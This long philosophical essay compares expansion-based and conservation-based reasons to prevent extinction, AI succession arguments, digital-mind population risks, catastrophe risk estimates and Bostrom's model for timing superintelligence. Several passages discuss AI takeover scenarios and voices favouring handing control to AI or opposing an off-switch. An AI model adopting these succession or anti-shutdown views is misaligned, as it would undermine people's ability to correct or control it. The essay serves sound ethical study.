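Mogensen notes that some philosophers think a being's preferences might matter morally even if it has no conscious experience. If they are right, a future of machines without experience could contain a great deal of value or disvalue that we would find very hard to recognise.

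The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have suggested creating AI successors partly as insurance, in case humanity is going to die out anyway. Alexandre Erler's commentary on their proposal, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, questions what such a future would be worth if the successors were not conscious, and raises the worry that the proposal could make us too quick to accept extinction as inevitable. But a conservationist can want successors in case of disaster and still object to any that would require humans to make way for them. Even successors that feel nothing could be worth having if they preserved humanity's records and there was some chance that a conscious being would one day find them.

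### The public argument over succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested decades ago that it could be desirable for AI to replace us. By 2025, people who worked in AI were holding events about the idea, including a symposium called “Worthy Successor” organised by the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella. In a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says that the goal of advanced AI should be a mind so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

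Faggella cares about the quality of the mind in charge, and his reason has little to do with the number of good lives. His view therefore resembles Mogensen's suggestion that what matters is which values govern the future. But a mind could be extremely capable and still have terrible aims.

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in March 2025 for his work in AI, compares AIs to children. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, that parents would not want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked about AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was “anything sacred about human DNA”. The objection to killing eight billion people doesn't depend on their DNA being sacred, though he may be right that it isn't. The comparison with children is also compatible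 with stopping such AIs, since parents who would refuse the button would still stop a grown son from murdering the rest of the family.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that in the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, whether or not they share DNA. He counts AIs as descendants because they are inheriting as much of our culture as possible. They are the reverse of Frick's mayflies, who have human bodies but no inheritance.

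Hanson's argument is closer to conservation than to expansion, because it rests on continuity. But he defines descendants very broadly, and accepts that pebbles you kick, and the pebbles they hit, are technically your descendants too. He thinks descendants deserve more indulgence if they inherit more of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread. An AI that killed our human descendants would do badly on the third criterion. His criteria also leave out whether the successors are happy, or even conscious, which most people would want to know before leaving them the world.

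Others describe succession as humanity's purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main system. Elon Musk used the same image in an October 2026 post, quoted in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be “a great success condition for a biological bootloader”. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, though Musk did not write that humans must disappear. The comparison is a weak argument for succession, because even if evolution had made us to build machines, we would have no obligation to step aside afterwards, just as children have no obligation to follow the career their parents had in mind.

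Some people who want radical change reject this kind of succession. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes those who want newly built AIs to displace us from those who want to become posthuman themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appears to belong to the second group. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 essay in which he said humans could either serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away, or merge with it. In a 2016 interview, he said he would love to have his brain uploaded.

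Torres opposes both groups. People who hold what Torres calls the coexistence view want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans, but Torres thinks posthumans would find us useless and want our resources. This is a serious risk, though people do look after groups and creatures that cost more than they produce. Shulman and Bostrom mention the elderly, the disabled, the British Royal Family and white rhinos, although the rhinos are still in danger.

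Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to oppose AI succession. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay by Jan Kulveit, examines why the idea of succession might spread. Thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and people can relieve the pain by deciding that replacement would be heroic, desirable or inevitable. That is a reason to distrust the idea when it feels comforting, but it does not show that the idea is false. Fear of death might equally explain why people reject it.

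Teslo's main concern is a future in which humans survive but AI is in control. After moving to San Francisco, she met people working on AI who hoped that humanity would hand control to a benevolent superintelligence. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if we had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned with our values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and ours. Humans might live in comfort under such a system, but it would still be an AI successor, because it would have replaced us as the agent shaping the future.

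Arguments from expansion give little reason to object to the handover if it leads to more good lives. But for someone who values humanity as a species that argues, makes mistakes and corrects them, a great deal would be lost even if nobody died. The handover might pass Mogensen's test if humanity as a whole had thought about it carefully and agreed, but not if the staff of one company had decided on everyone's behalf. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come from, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

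### Would anyone be there, and what would they want?

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AIs would not differ from us in any morally relevant way and would deserve similar consideration. As their creators, we would probably owe them more than we owe strangers. However, the possibility of such AIs does not establish whether a particular system is one of them.

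Someone who maximises expected value could favour replacing humans with digital minds even while strongly doubting that those minds would be conscious. Suppose the resources that support one person could support 120 digital minds, which would be equally happy if they were conscious. If the probability that they are conscious is c, replacing the person produces an expected 120c happy lives and loses one. Replacement therefore has the higher expected value whenever c is above 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. Even someone 95% sure that digital minds would not be conscious would expect six happy lives in return for the one lost.

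If we could first find out whether artificial successors would have minds, waiting would be better than replacing ourselves now. It would give a 5% chance of 120 lives and a 95% chance of keeping the one we have, for an expected total of 6.95. In a future lasting a billion years, a delay of ten thousand years would use up only one part in a hundred thousand. But we may never find out, and Shiller himself calls it very reasonable to doubt that we ever could. The calculation would then still favour replacement, even though the odds would be nineteen to one against the successors having minds. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the calculation.

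The values of AI successors are also uncertain. Shiller assumes that we could make our successors wise, caring and emotionally stable, but an AI that took control against our wishes would not be one we had chosen. Even if it had learned from human writing, it might care about nothing that we care about. It might also create other minds and treat them badly, and the efficiency that makes super-beneficiaries possible could make misery just as easy to produce. The danger therefore matters for arguments from expansion as well as arguments from conservation.

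### Displacement without killing

An AI that killed everyone would do something terribly wrong, however happy its own descendants were. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, examines reasons for thinking such an extinction bad. One is that people have a right not to be killed, even to make room for better lives. Someone who holds the total view but also accepts this right could welcome voluntary succession and still condemn a massacre.

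But humans could lose their place without anyone violating that right. Suppose machines have taken most jobs, so a government pays each of its ten billion people $10,000 a year, or $100 trillion in total. Digital minds then copy themselves until there are 990 billion of them, each with an equal claim to the payment. The same money now comes to $100 each, which might be plenty for a digital mind but not enough to feed a human. Shulman and Bostrom argue that familiar principles such as equal treatment, political equality and the freedom to reproduce could together have results like this. If each copy also had a vote, humans could not change the rules.

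One response is to avoid creating such minds. Someone with a person-affecting view can object to creating them because they would harm those of us already here. But since these minds would be people too, that objection no longer helps once they exist.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans had the same abilities as digital minds. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many babies each person could have, or require parents to prove that they could support them. If people could duplicate themselves, we might make them share one vote with all their copies. Rules like these would protect humans without treating digital minds as inferior.

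The rules would have to last even when digital minds vastly outnumbered us. We could try to design the minds so that most of them wanted to keep the rules in place, but it is unclear whether that would be fair to them. Parents are free to raise their children to respect their elders, but many of us would feel differently about parents who altered an embryo's genes to guarantee it.

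## How each reason ranks the risks

The reason extinction is bad determines whether some other outcomes would be nearly as bad or much less bad. These outcomes include humans surviving but losing their dominant position in the world, a war that humanity survives, and a future spent entirely on Earth. People who agree about preventing extinction can therefore disagree about which other disasters matter most, and about where to spend money that could go toward preventing any of them.

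### Six catastrophes

The table compares six catastrophes. The expansion column is based on the total view and the assumption that future lives would be mostly good. The conservation column is based on the assumption that humanity, its cultures and its projects are worth keeping. Both columns leave out the harm to people alive now.

| Catastrophe | Expansion | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills all humans but spares other animals | Nearly total loss, unless another species takes our place | Total loss |
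| A nuclear war kills most people, and the survivors rebuild | Small loss if recovery is certain | Serious loss |
| Humanity lives well on Earth but never leaves it | Nearly total loss | Little loss |
| AI systems take over and kill everyone | Nearly total loss, unless the AIs have good lives | Total or nearly total loss |
| AI systems rule, and humans live on without power | Nearly total loss, unless the AIs have good lives | Partial loss |
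| Most cultures disappear, with no early deaths | Little loss, unless later lives are worse | Serious loss |

The pandemic is the simplest case. It leaves no humans, so there will be no more good human lives and nobody to speak the languages or continue the science.

Suppose the survivors of the nuclear war need a thousand years to rebuild. That is a millionth of the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable, so someone who counts future lives should regard the delay as trivial. But if there is even a 1% chance that the survivors never rebuild, the expected loss is 1% of the whole future, ten thousand times as much. A conservationist would regret more than the delay even if recovery were certain, because many languages, archives and orchestras would be lost, and a new civilization just as good as ours would not bring them back. So a conservationist has a reason to bury copies of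 the world's libraries even if the survivors could rebuild without them.

The two kinds of reason disagree most about permanent stagnation. Suppose a billion people live comfortably on Earth for the next billion years and never settle anywhere else. On the total view, that would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly all the lives in Bostrom's estimates are beyond Earth. To a conservationist, it looks more like a success, because humanity would last more than three thousand times as long as it has so far and keep nearly everything it cares about.

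Some conservationists would still object. If science stopped too, Knutzen could say that humanity had left its work unfinished. And when the Earth became uninhabitable, people who wanted humanity to continue would want it to move, but they would need only one new home and would have most of a billion years to find it.

Stagnation can also seem tolerable to people who care about future lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, on Earth or beyond it, without war and with very little animal suffering. The essay reports the intuition that we should not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of a better future and painless extinction otherwise, however good that future would be. Anyone who shares that intuition must think the best possible future is at most a thousand times as good as the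 utopia, even though about 10²² star systems are within reach. On the total view, the best future would be far more than a thousand times as good.

People who find stagnation tolerable because they put a ceiling on how good the future can be may end up with a case against survival itself. It is hard to believe in a matching limit on how bad the future can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If a utopia the size of our solar system is already close to the ceiling, then a chance of more than about one in 10²² that somebody will fill every reachable star system with suffering is enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Conservationists avoid this problem because their argument doesn't rely on a ceiling on total well-being.

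If AI systems take over and kill everyone, a conservationist would judge the loss to be about as great as in the pandemic, or slightly smaller if the machines keep using our mathematics and playing our music. For someone who counts good lives, the size of the loss depends on whether the machines have good lives.

An AI might also take control and let us live. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligence that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as we conserve giant pandas. On the total view, if people could otherwise have filled a galaxy, a reserve of ten billion contented people is hardly better than no people at all. A conservationist would value the reserve highly, provided its inhabitants could still raise children, argue about books and do physics. But humanity would no longer govern itself, and whatever it kept would be insecure. If there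 were a 1% chance each century that the AI would stop maintaining the reserve, humanity could expect to last only about ten thousand years.

The loss of most cultures reverses the ranking. Suppose everyone comes to share one prosperous global culture over the next two centuries, and thousands of languages and literatures fall out of use. Nobody dies early, and the number of future lives is unchanged. A conservationist might reasonably think this worse than never leaving Earth. Someone who counts good lives would have much less reason to mind, unless the lost traditions contained ideas that would have helped later generations live better.

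### If someone else would fill the gap

The pandemic spares other animals, and their descendants might one day build a civilization. Our ancestors were small mammals when the asteroid killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and the Earth probably has time for other animals to evolve as far. Nobody knows how likely that is. As far as we know, evolution has produced only one species capable of building rockets in nearly four billion years.

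If there is a 20% chance that another species would eventually settle the stars and live there as well as we would have, the expansion-based loss from the pandemic is only 80% of what it would otherwise be. The wait would add little to that loss. Ord estimates that one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year, so a wait of a hundred million years would put about 2% of it out of reach.

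An AI takeover might remove that second chance, because machines seeking the Earth's resources for themselves could kill the other animals too, or prevent any rival from arising. If the machines had no experiences, preventing one percentage point of takeover risk would then be worth 1.25 times as much as preventing one percentage point of pandemic risk. If the chance of a replacement species were 90%, the ratio would be ten to one.

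If aliens would settle the galaxies we leave empty, our survival adds only the difference in value between what we would do with those galaxies and what they would do. If their lives would be better than ours, that difference would be negative, and an expansion-based reason would count against human survival.

None of this makes much difference to a conservationist. If intelligent crows composed music fifty million years from now, it would be good that their music existed, but it would not save ours, just as founding a new orchestra does not save an old one. Bostrom, however, defines humanity broadly as intelligent life from Earth, so by his definition the crows would count as humanity's return and our disappearance as an interruption.

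### Two programmes

The disagreement about stagnation can change how people should spend money. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 50% chance of settling space. Two programmes cost the same. Programme A lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%. Programme B leaves that risk unchanged but raises the chance of settlement, given survival, from 50% to 51%.

| What counts | Value of A | Value of B |
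|---|---|---|
| Only settled futures, worth 1 each | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 |
| Only survival, worth 1 | 0.001 | 0 |

If only settled futures count, B is worth 16 times as much as A. If only survival counts, B is worth nothing.

Most of the factor of 16 comes from the assumption that B moves its probability ten times as far. A one-point increase in the chance of settlement is worth only 1.6 times as much as a one-point increase in the chance of survival (0.8 against 0.5). The calculation also requires that B determine whether humanity ever settles space. If humanity would otherwise have left Earth ten thousand years later, B only speeds up settlement, which adds very little value when the future is billions of years long.

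Both programmes reduce existential risk in Bostrom's sense, since never settling space would be an existential catastrophe. The chance of avoiding every such catastrophe starts at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A raises it to 40.05% and B to 40.8%. B is therefore the better programme under maxipok, Bostrom's rule of minimising existential risk, even though it does nothing to prevent extinction.

Many people have both kinds of reason. Suppose survival is worth s in itself and settlement adds 1. A is then worth 0.001 × (s + 0.5), while B is still worth 0.008. A is better only if s is greater than 7.5, meaning that survival in itself matters more than 7.5 times as much as everything settling the stars would add. A conservationist may well think it matters that much, but on the total view it could not if Bostrom's numbers are even roughly right.

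### Securing the future or improving it

Settling space is only one way to improve a future in which humanity survives. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) makes a general case for such improvements. It uses "Surviving" to mean avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "Flourishing" to mean the quality of the future if we avoid them.

In his main example, we have an 80% chance of surviving, but if we do, the future will be only 10% as good as the best one we could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, without reducing the risk, would add 90 points to the value of a future we have an 80% chance of reaching, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to just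 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain. If survival were at 99% and quality at 1%, the ratio would be almost ten thousand.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays in the series together (*Better Futures Discussion Thread*), defend the low figure for quality by arguing that a near-best future is a narrow target, which later generations are unlikely to aim for and hit. MacAskill says that people asked to describe utopia may picture our own society without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we already want. He thinks such a world could be wonderful and still fall far short of the best one.

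Suppose a conservationist thinks a common-sense utopia would keep nearly everything worth keeping, and so would have 90% of the value of the best future she hopes for. With the same 80% chance of survival, removing the risk gains 0.2 × 90%, or 18%. Perfecting the future gains 0.8 × 10%, or 8%, which is less than half as much. MacAskill's factor of 36 therefore depends on how much better the best future is than common-sense utopia, and people who do not value expansion have less reason to think the gap is large.

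MacAskill adds that a world on the verge of extinction is probably badly coordinated, so the futures we save by preventing extinction may be worse than average. He also thinks that improving the future is more neglected, because most people already have selfish reasons to fear a catastrophe. But he is not confident that it should come first. The strongest argument against his view, he says, is that it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve the future. His suggestions include preventing a few people from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, and making careful decisions about the rights of digital minds. *Better Futures* also lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction. A war that humanity recovers from might matter a great deal to someone who cares about expansion, because it could change who shapes the future and what they value.

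*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, tries to show that reducing existential risk can make things worse. In its example, terrorists may soon be able to make a weapon that kills everyone, and the world's governments are considering a powerful world government to stop them. It would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently tighten control over citizens, making the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, yet accepting is the right choice under Maxipok.

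Conservationists could accept or reject the world government, depending on what they want to conserve. Someone who cares only that humanity continues should accept it, but someone who wants to keep humanity's many cultures might refuse because it would harm those cultures.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so criticising it requires finding a better rule, not just a few cases where it goes wrong. The same reader suggested that most of the ways in which a society could permanently fix its values or institutions would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. These outcomes would already count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean trying to prevent them. A loss that large is plausible for a permanent dictatorship, but less so for a treaty that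 gives half the galaxies to people who use them well and half to people who do not.

Another reader questioned whether dividing up space helps MacAskill's case. Among a vast number of independent groups, good and bad societies would tend to average out, and nobody now could do much to change the average, so surviving until the division would matter most. But this objection assumes that the groups differ independently. If they all inherited the same mistaken belief, for example that digital workers cannot suffer, averaging would not remove it.

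A third, practical objection is that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. MacAskill's own proposal partly avoids this problem. He wants the world to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures are still open. Rival powers could support that without agreeing on which future to aim for, although each might still suspect the others of trying to get ahead.

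Earlier in 2025, the same forum held an Existential Choices debate week. Participants voted on whether an additional person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction than by increasing the value of futures where we survive. MacAskill and Mogensen were among those who agreed to answer questions, according to the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*.

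The participants soon disagreed about what they were voting on. The organisers had defined "our" to mean intelligent life from Earth. One person in the *Discussion Thread* chose to ignore this definition, pointing out that it would allow an AI to kill every human without causing extinction, as long as the AI survived. An organiser suggested counting a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world of machines with no such value as extinction. Another participant objected that people would then have to decide what is morally valuable before they could say whether extinction had happened.

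Several participants who favoured preventing extinction thought it was easier to influence. Extinction is permanent, while the effects of most other things we do to shape the distant future may fade. One was also uneasy about choosing a future for other people, because a vision that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. Preventing extinction leaves more of the choice to those people. Some participants on the other side doubted that the future would be good enough to be worth securing. One, who saw no value in creating happy people, did not care from an impartial standpoint whether humanity died out in five hundred or six hundred years.

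The argument about permanence is the most persuasive of these for someone who values expansion, but it has become less decisive. If a few governments or companies could use AI to make the world's institutions permanent, extinction would no longer be the only possible permanent change.

### How likely each catastrophe is

In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. He thought a full-scale nuclear war was much more likely, at about 5%, but that humanity would probably recover from it.

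Newer estimates come from larger groups but often concern different events. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports a December 2024 survey of AI researchers that was published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses 2025 forecasts of pandemics and nuclear war from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

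| Event | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or a similar permanent loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| An engineered pathogen cuts the population by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 7.6% | Shulman and Thornley |
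| Thermonuclear war before 2070 | 11% | Shulman and Thornley |

Only a tenth of the AI researchers invited to the survey replied, and those at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The median answer to the same question had been 5% in 2023. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, notes that people received different versions of the question that year, each with a median of 5% or 10%.

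The question's wording makes it hard to rank catastrophes. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the researchers had to estimate the chance of “human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species”, which combines two rows of the table of catastrophes. On the total view, combining them matters little if the AIs' lives have no value, since both outcomes destroy almost everything of value. A conservationist needs separate estimates. If a researcher's 10% consists of 4% for extinction and 6% for disempowerment, and disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, the combined risk is equivalent to a 7% chance of extinction.

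The panel's question concerns deaths, so it leaves out an AI that takes control peacefully and includes disasters from which humanity would recover. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, gave a figure for extinction alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he puts it at more than 10% within the next decade. The panel's median is far lower. Even if AI progress is rapid, it is only a 5% chance by 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and extinction cannot be more likely than that. Hubinger knows the technology well, but his figure is one person's judgment about something that has never happened.

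Estimates for smaller disasters are much higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changes. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so we can infer almost nothing about extinction from these figures. Some of the risks could still matter for the long term in other ways, such as the concentration of power, which was one of five risks that stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards.

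The panel thinks AI accounts for about two-thirds of the risk this century of any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. AI therefore ranks high for nearly everyone. Nuclear war is where the choice of reason changes the order most. By Ord's figures, its existential risk is a thirtieth of that from engineered pandemics. But suppose a conservationist considers a nuclear war followed by recovery to be a fifth as bad as extinction. The roughly 4.9% chance of such a war adds the equivalent of about one percentage point of extinction risk, which makes nuclear war more than a third as important as the 3% risk from pandemics. (Pandemics that humanity survives would add something on the other side.)

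### What people alive now have reason to pay for

The arguments from expansion and from conservation both give strong reasons to prevent the deaths of everyone on Earth. The interests of people alive now do too, and Shulman and Thornley argue that those interests alone would justify spending much more on prevention than governments currently do.

Combining Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war gives a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade, of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

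Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could take, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill five billion of the world's nine billion people, the measures would save an expected 181,500 American lives. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million when it assesses safety measures. At $7 million each, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is $517 billion, which is still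 more than the cost.

The result depends on the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. If only Americans now alive count, the measures break even when they lower the risk by a little under 0.08 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and they expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion. If both estimates are right, the benefits to all Americans would be over five times the costs.

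The evidence is firmer for pandemic prevention, which accounts for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost annually, so the case for them doesn't depend on a forecast of human extinction.

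The case for spending on AI safety relies more on guesswork, although the spending would cost only about $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley also treat Ord's 10% estimate for AI as the risk of an event that kills five billion people, but Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which could leave everyone alive under AI rule. If half of his figure covered such outcomes, the combined risk of mass death over a century would be about 12.5% instead of 17%, which would still be high enough to justify a lot of spending.

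Shulman and Thornley believe that a government guided by this kind of cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important. They also think only the first could stay in office, because the second might have to cut pensions, medical care and arts funding for tiny reductions in risk, which most voters would not accept.

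Their argument covers catastrophes that kill people soon. It gives no reason to prevent stagnation that begins after everyone alive has died, and little reason to preserve a language that its last speakers are content to give up. It also gives little support to some measures against extinction. For example, governments could build refuges, perhaps deep underground, where a few thousand people trained to restart civilization would live cut off from everybody else. A refuge would save hardly anyone now alive, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Someone who cares about future lives would want it built, and so would a conservationist, who would also want it to have a good library.

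Shulman and Thornley say that governments should pay for refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to, and that people who care about the long-term future should try to persuade citizens to pay. Arguments from conservation may be more persuasive than estimates of 10⁵² future lives, since people already pay to protect old buildings and endangered animals they never expect to see.

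## How fast to build superintelligence

Suppose engineers could build superintelligence soon, at some risk that it would kill everyone, and that each further year of safety research would lower the risk. But while they waited, cancer and old age would kill many people now alive whom superintelligence might have saved. How long to wait therefore depends on whether we are trying to protect humanity's future or the people already here.

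### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how fast to build superintelligence if the goal is to benefit people alive now. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared our aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

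His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy if

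(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

A 90% risk would still be worth taking on the first set of figures, because a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years averages 140 years. Only somebody who thinks disaster is almost certain, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in their 2025 book calling for a global ban on advanced AI, would have to refuse that risk. Bostrom adds that the acceptable risk could be even higher, since a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone.

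### How long to wait

Bostrom then adds safety research to the model. The risk of disaster starts at some level and falls by a fixed fraction, g, each year. Until the launch, people die at a rate of one in forty a year, which matches an average of 40 years left. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.0007), and r, which equals −ln(1 − g), is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk is already lower than this, people alive now do best to launch immediately.

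Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a twentieth each year. Waiting one year would lower it to 47.5% and raise the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 52.5%. A person has a 97.5% chance of living through that year, so her chance of reaching the long life would be 0.975 × 52.5%, or 51.2%. That is better than 50%, so she should wait. Almost nine years later, when the risk has fallen to 32%, waiting another year would no longer improve her chance.

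The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to an initial risk of 50%. The last two columns use a 3% discount rate, so a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year we wait for it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait, discounted | Risk at launch, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
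| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Without discounting, very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the launch safe, while slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the years people spend waiting.

Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the long life that a successful launch would bring. At a 3% rate, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years, while an expected 40 years is worth 18, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom says that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is high, but in the slowest case here it turns an immediate launch into a 29-year wait. Discounting can also shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life now, since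 impatient people want the improvement sooner. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the discounted wait drops from 15.3 years to 5.7.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that one in forty people die each year, which gives the right average for the years people have left but has too many of them dying early. The actual 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. If the death rate stayed there, the best wait in the undiscounted 5% case would be about 28 years instead of nine. That is too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it shows that the best wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate.

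The best launch date for a person also depends on how long they expect to live. In the same case, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects another sixty should want to wait about fifteen years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old, the sick and the poor, would favour an earlier launch.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once a system is ready to launch and researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. It might also become a permanent ban. By his figures, such a ban would be a terrible loss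 for people alive now. Believers in expansion would also see it as a terrible loss if humanity could not settle space without superintelligence, but a conservationist might hardly mind.

### The argument Bostrom made in 2003

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that utilitarians who count all possible future lives should accept a delay of millions of years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The 2026 paper cites this result without retracting it. It takes the perspective of people alive now and leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist, for future work.

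The 2003 paper also considered people alive now. If none of them would live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, each of them would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. Bostrom thought this put extinction in the same broad class as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

But he also thought it would be overconfident to put the probability of radical life extension in our time below 1%. Someone who lived to share in settling the stars might gain an astronomical amount, if extra years and greater mental powers kept making life better. For that to happen, people alive now would have to survive along with humanity, and they might need advanced technology soon. Bostrom concluded that someone who cares only about people alive now has to balance the risk that they die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe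 kills them. The 2026 paper quantifies this tradeoff.

Humanity does not die of old age, so it can wait longer than an individual can. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In this model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. Suppose those dangers add up to a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, and a successful launch would end them. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current value, humanity should wait about 64 years, until the risk is below 2%.

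Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should. Spreading better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, because it could persuade such people to launch superintelligence sooner.

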